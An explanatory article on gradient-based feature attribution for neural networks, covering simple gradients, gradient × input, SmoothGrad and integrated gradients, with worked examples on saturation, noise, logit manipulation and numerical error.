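# Simple gradients and integrated gradients as explanations of neural network decisions

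## What a feature attribution is

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine learning model by giving each input a number for how much it contributed to that output. For a network that labels photographs, the inputs are pixel values, so the attributions can be used to see which parts of the picture the label depended on. For a network that processes text, the inputs are words or pieces of words. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, say that a main reason for wanting explanations is to check for accidental patterns in the data, which a network can exploit to reach high accuracy. Attributions can also be shown to users alongside an output. For example, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, apply them to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs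 of the retina, so that a doctor can see which parts of the image contributed to the grade.

Two well-known methods compute attributions from gradients, or slopes. The simple gradient is the slope of the output at the given input. Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, use the average slope along a line from a reference input to the given input. Both methods work on a trained network without changing it.

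### The network as a function

Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, treats neural networks as function approximators. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets the weights so that the formula fits a body of data. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is a function that turns a list of numbers into other numbers. For example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers.

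An attribution explains a single number, so the user first has to choose which output of the network to explain. We call this output F(x), where x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the input. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then usually applies the softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Either the logit or the probability of a class can serve as F. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), uses the logit. Sundararajan and colleagues define F as a function with values between 0 and 1, which fits a probability. The choice can change the explanation. The probability of "rooster" depends on the logits of all the classes, so a patch of the image can raise it by lowering the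 logit for "hen", without changing the logit for "rooster".

In a language model, F is typically the logit or probability of one possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, F may be the logit or probability of an action. It may also be the action's value, which is the network's estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action.

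### Slopes and how to compute them

The partial derivative of F with respect to xᵢ, written ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the slope of F in the direction of that one input. It is approximately the change in F divided by the change in xᵢ when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount and the other inputs stay fixed. If the slope is 5.5, raising xᵢ by 0.01 raises F by about 0.055. The gradient is the list of all n slopes at one particular x, and the slopes may be quite different at another x.

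Backpropagation computes the slopes for all inputs together, whereas estimating them by nudging one input at a time takes at least one run of the network per input. A network is a long sequence of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, each with a known derivative. The forward pass runs these operations and stores every intermediate value. The backward pass then applies the chain rule of calculus once per operation, starting from the output, whose slope with respect to itself is 1, and working back towards the inputs. For each operation that used a given value, it multiplies the slope of the output with respect to the operation's result by the slope of that result with respect to the value. The sum of these products is the slope of the output with respect to that value.

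*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) uses the function y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5 as a worked example. The forward pass gives ln 2 = 0.693, the product 10 and sin 5 = −0.959, so y = 11.652. The backward pass starts with the slope of y with respect to each of these terms, which is 1 for the logarithm and the product and −1 for the sine. The input x₁ affects the logarithm with slope 1/2 and the product with slope 5, so its total slope is 5.5. The input x₂ affects the product with slope 2 and the sine with slope cos 5 = 0.284, so its total slope is 2 − 0.284 = 1.716. One backward pass gives both slopes, and it would still give all of them if the function had a hundred thousand inputs.

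According to the same survey, the whole calculation takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two or three times as much; Ye gives four to five. In a timing test on a physics formula with 50 variables, the backward method took about twice as long as the formula itself, and nudging took almost 29 times as long. The backward method needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values until the backward pass has used them. Gradients are appealing for attribution in large part because they need so little computation. According to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they need only one or a few passes, while perturbation methods need at least one altered input per feature.

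In training, backpropagation computes the slopes of the network's error with respect to its weights. For an attribution, the weights stay fixed, and backpropagation computes the slopes of the output F with respect to the inputs.

A layer of a network typically forms weighted sums of the values from the layer before and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. The backward pass therefore leaves the slope unchanged at a ReLU with a positive input and sets it to zero at one with a negative input, which cuts off that route from the output to the inputs.

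A network whose only non-linear parts are ReLUs is piecewise linear. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) describes such a function as a collection of linear models, each valid in its own neighbourhood. The slopes of F with respect to its inputs stay constant while the same ReLUs are on, but can jump when one switches on or off. Modern large language models often use smoother functions, such as SwiGLU, so the slopes change gradually.

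### Attributions, baselines and heat maps

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution of the prediction F(x), relative to a second input x′ called the baseline, as a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). They justify the baseline by the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. A network has no direct way to represent a feature's absence, so the baseline stands in for it. For images, they use a black picture. For text, they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the network, with zeros.

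*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method more broadly, as any rule that takes a function and an input and returns one score per feature. This definition includes the simple gradient, which needs no baseline.

A heat map shows an attribution in colour, laid out in the shape of the image. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual scheme, with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it. A colour image has three scores per pixel, and one can add them to get a single score.

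### A linear model, and what goes wrong without one

There is one kind of model for which a good score is easy to find. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results and a constant:

F(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Ancona and colleagues use a forecast of a person's capital in ten years from two investments, F = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Suppose the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The forecast is $115,000, of which the first investment supplies 1.05 × 100,000 = $105,000 and the second 10 × 1,000 = $10,000. (The paper prints $1,000 for the second, evidently a slip, since its total is right.)

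Weight times value is a natural score here because the scores add up to the forecast, apart from the constant b, which belongs to no feature. Each score is also the amount the forecast would change if that feature were set to zero. Removing the second investment lowers the forecast by exactly $10,000, however much money is in the first. If the reference case is something other than zero, the score becomes the weight times the difference, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). According to Sundararajan and colleagues, practitioners regularly inspect such products to debug the predictions of linear models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that, for a linear model, this score is the only one that satisfies three of the usual formal requirements on an attribution.

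A deep network may have millions of weights, but none of them is the weight of a single pixel. *Robust Explainability* (2021) points out that a linear model's parameters can serve as attributions because they are its slopes, but a non-linear network's parameters cannot. The obvious fix is to multiply each feature's value by the network's slope at x with respect to that feature, instead of by a weight. This method is called gradient × input, and on a linear model it gives the same scores as multiplying each weight by its feature's value.

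Gradient × input can fail badly on other models, because the slope at x may be very different from the slope elsewhere. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output is 0 at x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient × input gives the input a score of zero, even though it is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 increases the output from 0 to 1.

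Logistic regression, a linear model whose output is converted to a probability p, has a milder form of this problem. The logit is linear in the features, but the slope of the probability with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Every feature's slope is therefore about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, even though the weights are the same.

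Features can also act jointly. For example, f = x₁x₂ equals 1 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Setting either feature to zero removes the whole output, so the two losses sum to 2, twice the output. Gradient × input also gives each feature a score of 1, so its scores have the same total. Because each feature's effect depends on the other feature, its share of the output cannot be calculated as a weight times its value.

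### Two meanings of importance

A feature's "importance" can mean the effect of a small change in it, or its share of the difference between this output and the output for a reference case. The two meanings rank the investments differently, and both rankings are correct. Someone with another dollar to invest should compare the slopes, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. Someone who wants to know where the $115,000 comes from should compare the products, and the first investment accounts for over nine tenths of it.

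Montavon and colleagues explain the contrast using a network that detects cars. The slopes show what would make the image more or less of a car, while the more basic question is what makes it a car at all. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) illustrates the difference with a photograph that a network correctly classifies as a rooster, though yellow flowers hide part of the bird. Changing the flower pixels to reveal more of the rooster would most probably raise the score, so a map of slopes can mark those pixels strongly even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster.

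The simple gradient measures how a small change in a feature affects the output. IG measures how much each feature contributes to the difference between the network's outputs at the baseline and at the input. It multiplies the feature's distance from the baseline by the average slope with respect to that feature along the straight line from baseline to input. For the one-ReLU network above, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the entire change in the output. Gradient × input has the same aim as IG but uses only the slope at the input.

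Ancona and colleagues call attributions of the small-change kind local and those of the share kind global. (Elsewhere, "global" more often refers to a model's behaviour over a whole dataset.) They think people usually want an explanation to give the share, and that slopes are useful for finding out how to change an input to get a desired output. One such use is constructing adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny edits that change the network's answer. They also write that the two tasks converge when the model is linear. Their own investment example counts against this, at least for the scores, though a linear model does have one set of weights from which a user can work out both.

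*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* argues that no method can produce a single map that serves both purposes. Its argument starts with a linear model of D features, which has D + 1 parameters (D weights and a constant). A map with D scores is too small to summarise even this model.

### Why there is no ground truth

For most attributions, nobody knows the right answer. A classifier's label can be checked against the photograph, but there is no record of how much each pixel contributed to it, and for features that act jointly, it is doubtful that such a fact exists. In the example f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), IG with the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature one half. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives x₂ all the credit because x₁ already has its final value. Both splits are correct for their baselines. When two explanations differ, Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed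 to ask which is correct.

Indirect tests are also hard to interpret. If someone blanks out the pixels with the highest scores and the output drops, the scores may have been good, or the output may have dropped because the network was never trained on images with missing pixels. A heat map that highlights the leaf beneath a butterfly may reflect a fault in the method, or the network may really use leaves to recognise butterflies. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of confused faults of the method with faults of the model or side effects of altering the data. Judging maps by eye doesn't solve this problem because, as Ancona and colleagues warn, people favour maps that match their expectations, and they may mark down a map that reflects the network more closely.

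This is why the designers of attribution methods turned to axioms, properties that they choose in advance and can prove a method has or lacks. For example, one axiom requires the scores to add up to the change in the output. Taimeskhanov and Garreau find the usual axioms too restrictive. They consider methods that satisfy a common set of these axioms and whose scores change little when the function changes little. They show that for smooth functions that are close to linear, any such method must give nearly the same scores as gradient × input.

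## Simple gradients: the slope of the output at the input

The simple gradient scores each input feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, ∂F/∂xᵢ, at the given input. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining any classifier's decisions by the slopes of the class probability. Their examples, which were not deep networks, included a model that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations and a classifier that separates the iris species versicolor from two others. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and researchers have since mapped the slopes in the same way for agents that play video games.

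The iris example shows why one might want a separate explanation for each input. Petal size was the most important feature for both setosa and virginica, but in opposite directions, because setosa flowers have smaller petals than versicolor and virginica flowers have larger ones. A single weight for petal size cannot express this, but the slope can have opposite signs at a setosa flower and a virginica flower. The iris classifier produced only labels, which have no useful slopes, so Baehrens and colleagues fitted a smooth model to imitate it and used that model's slopes.

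### Computing a map

To explain why a network labels a photograph "gazelle", the user might choose the gazelle logit as the output F. After the forward pass, the backward pass starts with a slope of 1 at the gazelle logit and 0 at every other logit. It produces three slopes per pixel, one for each colour channel.

The user then decides whether to keep the signs of the slopes. Simonyan and colleagues used absolute values. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the better choice depends on the data. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive slope is evidence for the class. They found absolute values clearer for ordinary photographs, where the sign of the slope depends on whether an object, such as a ball, is lighter or darker than its background. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of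 Attributions* (2024), which tests methods on networks with planted triggers, also found that gradient methods consistently need absolute values to give good results.

To get one score per pixel from the three colour slopes, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. If the slopes for red, green and blue are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1, the pixel's score is 0.5. Adding the signed slopes would give −0.1, so the same pixel could look important under one rule and unimportant under the other.

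The last step is to turn the scores into brightness or colour. A few pixels usually have much larger slopes than the rest, and if they set the scale, the map may come out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the scores at the 99th percentile.

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether such maps locate objects. They treated the pixels in the top 5% of scores as examples of the object and those in the bottom 30% as examples of the background, then used a colour-based algorithm to separate the two and draw a box around the object. In a 2013 competition that allowed five guesses per image, this procedure failed on 46.4% of test images. The winner failed on 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on image labels, without boxes. Their entry from the year before, which was trained on boxes, failed on 50.0%. So large slopes tend to lie on or near the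 object, but this doesn't establish that the size of a slope measures how much a pixel contributed to the label.

### The gradient as a linear approximation

Simonyan and colleagues justify the method by starting with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly the pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but one can approximate it near a given image by a linear function. This is the first-order Taylor approximation:

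F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + δ₁ ∂F/∂x₁ + … + δₙ ∂F/∂xₙ

Here δ is a small change to the input, and the slopes, taken at x, play the same role as the linear model's weights.

For example, the function y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) has slopes 5.5 and 1.716 at (2, 5). If both inputs rise by 0.1, the slopes predict an increase of 0.722, and the actual increase is 0.726. If both rise by 1, the prediction is 7.22 and the actual increase is 7.73. As the step shrinks, the error shrinks faster than the step, so the gradient is exact for infinitesimal changes. In a network whose only non-linear parts are ReLUs, the prediction is exact even for a finite step, as long as no ReLU switches on or off.

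The simple gradient is the right tool for finding the effect of a tiny change. It needs only one backward pass and no baseline. It also does not depend on where the pixel scale starts. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give the same output for every picture, although one receives pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradient maps are identical.

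Gradient × input uses the same approximation to answer a different question. If the change δ takes the input all the way to a baseline x′, rearranging the formula gives

F(x) − F(x′) ≈ (x₁ − x′₁) ∂F/∂x₁ + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ) ∂F/∂xₙ

Each term on the right is one feature's gradient × input score, so the scores add up to an estimate of the difference between the two outputs. The estimate uses the slopes at x for the full distance to the baseline, so it can be far off if the slopes change along the way. Gradient × input is part of a Taylor expansion around x, because it uses the slopes at x, although Sarpong and Commey describe the expansion as being around the origin.

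They also write that the scores add up to the output only if the model is linear, but this condition is stricter than necessary. In a ReLU network with no added constants, scaling the input by any positive factor scales every intermediate value by the same factor. No ReLU switches on or off, so the output also scales by that factor. The network is therefore linear along the line from zero to x, and with a baseline of zero, the gradient × input scores add up exactly to F(x).

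Multiplying the gradient by the input always gives a score of 0 to a pixel whose value is 0. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if 0 stands for black, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. They also warn that the product tends to look sharper than the gradient partly because the photograph has sharp edges. The product also depends on the pixel scale, so gradient × input gives different maps of the same picture for the two networks with shifted pixel values.

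### Saturation

Saturation means that the output has stopped responding to a feature, as it has at x = 2 in the one-ReLU network of Sundararajan and colleagues, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The table follows the calculation at the baseline, x = 0, and at the input, x = 2:

| | x = 0 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − x | 1 | −1 |
| ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 |
| f(x) | 0 | 1 |
| Slope of the ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Slope of f | (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 1 | (−1) × 0 × (−1) = 0 |

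The slope of f is the product of three slopes, one for each operation: −1 for subtracting x from 1, the slope of the ReLU, and −1 for subtracting the ReLU's result from 1. At x = 2 the ReLU is off, so its slope is 0 and the product is 0. This slope is correct, since changing x from 2 to 1.9 or 2.1 has no effect on the output, but it is a mistake to read it as the feature's share of the output.

Baehrens and colleagues had already described a related problem. Suppose the data form three clusters in a horizontal row, and the middle cluster belongs to a different class from the other two, so the horizontal position decides the class. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class is at its maximum, so the slope is zero in every direction and the gradient provides no explanation for the input most typical of the class. Baehrens and colleagues suggest using second derivatives,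 which measure how fast the slopes change. These show that the horizontal position matters, but they don't single out left or right, since moving either way lowers the probability. Second derivatives don't help where the function is completely flat, as in the one-ReLU network at x = 2, because they are also zero there.

### Noise

Gradient maps of photographs are usually speckled. Some bright pixels lie on the object, while others seem scattered at random. One possible cause is that the slopes of a deep network change sharply when the input changes very slightly.

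Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied this in untrained networks with random weights. Their simplest network had one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each layer. They computed the slope of its output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one layer of ReLUs, the slope changed gradually from point to point. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the slope at one point gave almost no information about the slope at the next.

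The explanation comes from counting routes through the network. The slope of the output is a sum over all routes from the input to the output. A route contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are on, and nothing otherwise. Balduzzi and colleagues consider pairs of inputs for which half of the ReLUs in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Half of the ReLUs that are on for the first input are therefore also on for the second, so each additional layer halves the proportion of active routes that the two inputs share. Since routes with random weights are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two slopes is 1/2ᴸ after L layers, or about one in 17 million for 24 layers.

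Many image classifiers are residual networks, in which each layer's input is added to its output. The correlation falls much more slowly in these networks, roughly as 1/√L for L layers with the usual normalisation. For 100 layers, the predicted correlation is between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on how much the network scales down each layer's contribution.

These results do not transfer directly to the maps that people look at. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training, and two inputs that are close enough together activate the same ReLUs at any network depth. But Smilkov and colleagues found sharp changes in a trained classifier too. They plotted the slopes for a single pixel along a path between two photographs that look identical to a person. The slopes changed substantially, although the network classified every image on the path correctly.

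Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [∇F(x + ε₁) + … + ∇F(x + εₙ)]

The symbol ∇F stands for the list of all the slopes, and each ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got good maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Fifty copies take 50 backward passes instead of one. Eight years earlier, Baehrens and colleagues had similarly proposed averaging the gradients in a small box around the input, but their purpose was to reduce the influence of outliers in the training data.

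In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that the SmoothGrad maps were consistently more coherent than maps from the simple gradient or IG. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, in which case SmoothGrad hides part of the correct explanation.

Sarpong and Commey explain that the signed SmoothGrad average estimates the exact gradient of a smoothed function, whose value at x is the average of F over noisy copies of x. SmoothGrad therefore explains a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction. If the user takes absolute values before averaging, the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed version of F.

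Smoothing does little to fix saturation. In the one-ReLU network at x = 2, take noise with σ = 0.4, which is 20% of the range from 0 to 2. Only about six in a thousand noisy copies of the input fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average slope is about 0.006. IG's average slope is one half because it includes the region where the output was still rising.

SmoothGrad can also introduce noise of its own. A white pixel already has the maximum value, so half of the noisy copies push it above what a real image can contain. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to such out-of-range samples, and puts the proportion of this noise as high as 12.6%.

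### Logits or probabilities

A gradient map also depends on which output the user chose. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that one can change the gradient of every logit at will without changing any of the network's predictions. Let Fᵢ be the logit for class i, and add the same function g(x) to all the logits. The probability of class i becomes

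exp(Fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(Fᵢ) / [exp(g) Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ)] = exp(Fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ)

The factor exp(g) cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇Fᵢ to ∇Fᵢ + ∇g, where g can be any differentiable function.

For example, suppose a network has three inputs, with logits 3x₁ for "rooster" and 2x₂ for "hen". At x = (1, 1, 1), the logits are 3 and 2 and the probability of "rooster" is 0.73. The slopes of the rooster logit are (3, 0, 0). If we add 10x₃ to both logits, they become 13 and 12 and the probability is still 0.73, but the slopes of the rooster logit are now (3, 0, 10). The third input appears most important, although it doesn't affect any prediction.

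IG has the same problem when F is a logit. The IG scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their separate scores, so adding g to the logit adds g's IG scores to the map. With a baseline of zero, the scores for the rooster logit change from (3, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 10). Both sets correctly add up to the change in the logit from the baseline to the input, which is 3 in the first network and 13 in the second.

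*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect in VGG19, a well-known image classifier. An altered version of the network gives the same probabilities as the original, but its heat maps based on logits highlight the upper left corner regardless of the class. Its heat maps based on probabilities stay the same as the original's. Both kinds of map use the slopes at the network's last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels. Logit gradients may also differ without deliberate tampering. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could, in principle, produce networks with the same probabilities near an input but very different logit gradients. This does not show how often ordinary training produces large differences.

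Explaining the probability, or the difference between two logits, avoids this problem because g cancels in both. In the example, the slopes of the rooster logit minus the hen logit are (3, −2, 0) with or without the extra term. But the slopes of a probability are close to zero when the network is confident, as in logistic regression. Probabilities also depend on the logits of the other classes, which is why Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits when they generated images typical of a class.

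Srinivas and Fleuret also show that gradients of the training error, which depends only on the probabilities, are open to a weaker kind of manipulation. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple such as 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the error by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 10. In practice, explaining logits often works well. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions*, it located the relevant regions better than explaining probabilities did, for both gradient methods and methods that integrate gradients.

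Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients look sensible, even though they could be anything, because a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what the images in each class look like. The gradient of the "rooster" logit would then show how to make the picture look more like a typical picture of a rooster, whether or not those changes matter for telling roosters from hens. To test this, they trained small image classifiers with an extra loss term that improves the implicit model of the images. The gradients became less noisy and were better at picking out pixels that one can replace without hurting the network's accuracy.

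Srinivas and Fleuret then used the gradients of these specially trained networks to choose pixels for an ordinary network. These gradients were better than the ordinary network's own at finding pixels it could do without. A map can therefore do well on such a test because it shows where the object is, even if it comes from a different network. They advise against using logit gradients to explain classifiers.

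## Integrated gradients: adding up slopes from a baseline to the input

IG can give a feature credit even when saturation makes its simple gradient zero, because it uses the slopes along the whole line from the baseline to the input. For an input x and a baseline x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves along the line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the points in between are darker copies of the photograph. The integral adds up the slope of F with respect to xᵢ over all these points. Since α covers an interval of length 1, the result is the average slope. The factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the feature's change from its baseline value.

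The score is therefore in units of output, whereas a simple gradient is in units of output per unit of input. All the features change together along the line, so the slope for one pixel at α = 0.5 is calculated in a picture where every pixel is halfway between its baseline and final values.

### Why the scores add up

IG satisfies completeness, which means that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). To prove this, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule, the slope of g is

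g′(α) = (x₁ − x′₁) ∂F/∂x₁ + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ) ∂F/∂xₙ

where the partial derivatives are those at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. On the right, each term becomes one feature's IG score. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the same proof in vector notation.

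A ReLU network has kinks, where a ReLU switches on or off and the slope may not exist. The proof still works if the line crosses kinks only at separate points. We can then apply the theorem to each stretch between kinks and add the results. The values of F at the joins cancel because F is continuous.

Because of completeness, the scores can be added up to show how much a group of features contributed to a prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs together contributed −3%. But completeness only fixes the total, so it would still hold if we added 5 to one feature's score and subtracted 5 from another's.

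### Computing the scores

For most networks there is no convenient formula for the integral, so Sundararajan and colleagues approximate it by a Riemann sum, which replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points:

1. Choose the output F, the baseline x′ and the number of steps m.
2. For each k from 1 to m, construct the point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Run a forward and a backward pass at each point to get the slopes of F with respect to all the features.
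4. For each feature, add up the m slopes and divide by m.
5. Multiply each average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
6. Add up the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the two are not close, increase m and repeat.

They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. For a translation network they used 100 to 1,000 steps, because it was highly non-linear.

For example, the function F = min(1, x₁ + 0.5x₂) is 0 at the baseline (0, 0) and 1 at the input (2, 2). Near the input, x₁ + 0.5x₂ is about 3, so the output stays at its limit of 1 and the simple gradient is (0, 0).

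On the line from the baseline, both features equal 2α, so x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 3α. The output rises until α = 1/3 and then stays at 1. The slopes are 1 and 0.5 on the first third of the line and 0 on the rest, so their averages are 1/3 and 1/6. Each feature changes by 2 from the baseline to the input, and multiplying the averages by 2 gives IG scores of 2/3 and 1/3.

With 10 steps, the sum uses the slopes at α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Only the first three points lie on the rising part, so the average slopes are 0.3 and 0.15. With 100 steps, 33 points lie on the rising part.

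| | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IG, 10 steps | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| IG, 100 steps | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| IG, exact | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The totals should be 1, so the shortfalls of 0.1 and 0.01 are numerical error. The exact scores do not measure the effect of removing a feature. Setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero leaves the output at 1, because the other feature is enough to reach the limit.

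### Numerical error

The sum above takes the slope at the end of each step. The slopes in the example fall along the line, so the scores are too low. Taking the slope at the start of each of the 10 steps gives scores of 0.8 and 0.4, which are too high. The trapezoidal rule averages the two sets of scores and gives 0.7 and 0.35, for a total of 1.05.

For smooth functions, *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error. Each step contributes at most half the square of its width times the rate at which the integrand changes there. With evenly spaced points, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the bound. Placing the points closer together where the slopes change quickly can also reduce the error without adding steps.

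The check in step 6 can miss errors in individual scores, because those errors can cancel when the scores are added. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in the total equals the numerical error in integrating the sum of all the features' terms. The paper calls the integral "Aumann-Shapley", after an older method in economics.

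Let F = min(1, x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 1), with the input (3, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). The first term rises on the first third of the line from baseline to input and the second term rises on the rest, so the exact scores are 1 and 2. A single-step sum uses only the slopes at the input, which are 0 and 1, so it gives scores of 0 and 3. The total is still correct at 3, but x₁ gets a score of 0 instead of 1.

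In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) measured how large such errors are in practice. They developed a way to compute IG exactly for networks made of ReLUs and other piecewise linear parts. Their algorithm follows the line through the network layer by layer and finds every point where a ReLU switches on or off. The slopes are constant between two such points, so one gradient per stretch is enough. In the example with min(1, x₁ + 0.5x₂), two gradients would give the exact answer.

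They compared the exact scores with the usual approximation on three classifiers of small photographs, using a black baseline. At the number of steps where the approximate scores added up to approximately the right total, their average relative error was about 24%, 25% and 45% for the three networks. So individual scores can have errors well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues report, even when their total is approximately right.

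Sotoudeh and Thakur needed averages of 137 to 278 steps with one-sided sums, and 92 to 223 with the trapezoidal rule, to get within 5% of the exact scores and stay there as they added a few more steps. These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps. The trapezoidal rule was better on average but worse for some images on every network. Exact computation took far more gradients, from about 2,600 per image for the smallest network to 14,000 for the largest.

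A more direct check is to repeat the calculation with more steps and see whether the individual scores change. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) does this for a related method, which divides the change in the output among 16,384 routes through a network. With eight steps, the fewest tested, the error in the total was already below 1%. To check the individual scores, the paper compared the highest-scoring routes with those found using 512 steps. At 64 steps, the overlap was above 0.9 for the vast majority of 1,012 images.

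### Cost in backward passes

A simple gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. IG takes one of each per step, so with 300 steps it takes 300 times as much computation. The gradients at different points on the line do not depend on one another, so a computer can calculate many of them at once, which saves time but does not reduce the total computation.

The computation is usually manageable for a single explanation. It becomes a burden when the user needs many attributions, for example to penalise a network during training for relying on the wrong features. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, cite a case in which using IG in this way made training take thirty times as long. Averaging over several baselines also multiplies the number of gradients needed. *XU-RS* (2026) used 128 baselines in a calculation on a language model, with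 2,048 points for each of five baselines and 512 for each of the rest. This required 73,216 gradients, not counting trial runs and checks.

### When integrated gradients equal gradient × input

With m = 1, the Riemann sum uses only the slopes at the input, so it is the same as gradient × input. More steps change the result only if the slopes change along the line. In a linear model the slopes are constant, so both methods give wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Some trained networks come close to this. Ancona and colleagues found that IG, gradient × input and the other methods they compared were practically equivalent on a very shallow network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In that network, each word contributed to the output almost independently of its context.

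With a baseline of zero, IG also equals gradient × input for ReLU networks without biases (the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums). No ReLU in such a network switches on or off between zero and x, so the slopes are the same all along the line, and their average is the slope at the input.

Hesse and colleagues prove this for a broad class of networks, including networks with common operations such as taking the average or maximum of neighbouring values. The result applies to the logits, which grow in proportion to the input. IG and gradient × input generally differ for probabilities, which do not scale this way.

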